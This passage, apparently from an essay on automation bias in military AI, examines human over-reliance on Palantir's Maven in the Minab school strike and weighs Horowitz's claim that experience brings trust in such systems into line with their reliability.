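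Several failures were reported in the targeting of the Minab site. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a painted playground for years. At least one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Political leaders wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the regional command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

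The officials also said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If reviewers assumed a target was sound because Maven had not flagged it, they made an omission error, much like the mammogram readers who missed cancers that their aid had not marked. But the officials did not know why staff expected Maven to flag such problems, and they gave no example of a reviewer who skipped a check because of that expectation.

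A review without Maven probably would not have saved the school either. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people had compiled the faulty target list over many years. Reviewers would normally recheck a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the record. Safeguards had also failed in 2021, when a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

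In March, members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon had still not published its report by late September. Basic numbers are also missing, including how many of Maven's recommendations reviewers rejected and how many they approved wrongly. Without them, nobody can calculate an error rate for human review in this war. The accounts do support the claims that reviewers existed, that they were short of time, and that at least one serious error passed through every stage.

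Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. This may prevent another strike like the one on Minab. It also gives staff more reason to expect a flag whenever something is wrong, so they may check unflagged targets less carefully.

### Whether experience will reduce the bias

Horowitz expects this kind of overconfidence to fade. In his model, people at first think a new technology works better than it does, and this is when automation bias is most dangerous. Disappointment then produces a "trust gap", in which people underrate a technology that has improved. As they gain knowledge and experience, their expectations come to match reality.

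Horowitz has some evidence for parts of this. In his survey with Kahn, people with a little background in AI followed AI advice more often than those with a lot, and West Point cadets made fewer commission errors than the public. Soldiers surveyed almost a decade ago preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones, even when their capabilities were identical, which fits the idea of a trust gap. Kahn (2025) adds in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces control their users' training and procedures to an unusual degree. They could therefore speed up the learning that Horowitz describes.

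The accidents fit his sequence poorly. Petrov doubted a new system at the stage when the model predicts overconfidence. The Patriot incidents came 12 years after the system's celebrated use in the Gulf War, by which time the Army should have learned its limits. Army training had instead strengthened trust in the system. A few famous cases cannot refute a general tendency, but they show that users' trust does not necessarily come to match a system's reliability with time alone.

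Part of the difficulty is that "experience" can mean taking a course on how algorithms fail, which teaches people when to be suspicious, or seeing ten thousand correct outputs, which teaches them that suspicion is a waste of time. A review cited in Kahn and colleagues' paper on the cadets found the same effect of constant accuracy as Parasuraman did. Even perfect calibration would not solve this problem, because checking a very reliable machine is seldom worth the time.

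Horowitz cautions that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too recent to support even a weak empirical claim, and that not every technology goes through these stages. Accidents could also turn people against a technology that has become reliable. He suggests that slightly too little trust in missile warning systems might help protect against automation bias.

Missile warning is also where people can learn the least from experience. Developers would have to train an AI system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Over a career, the officers who use the system might see several false alarms and learn what those look like, but they would probably never see a real attack, so they could not learn from experience how often the system would miss one.
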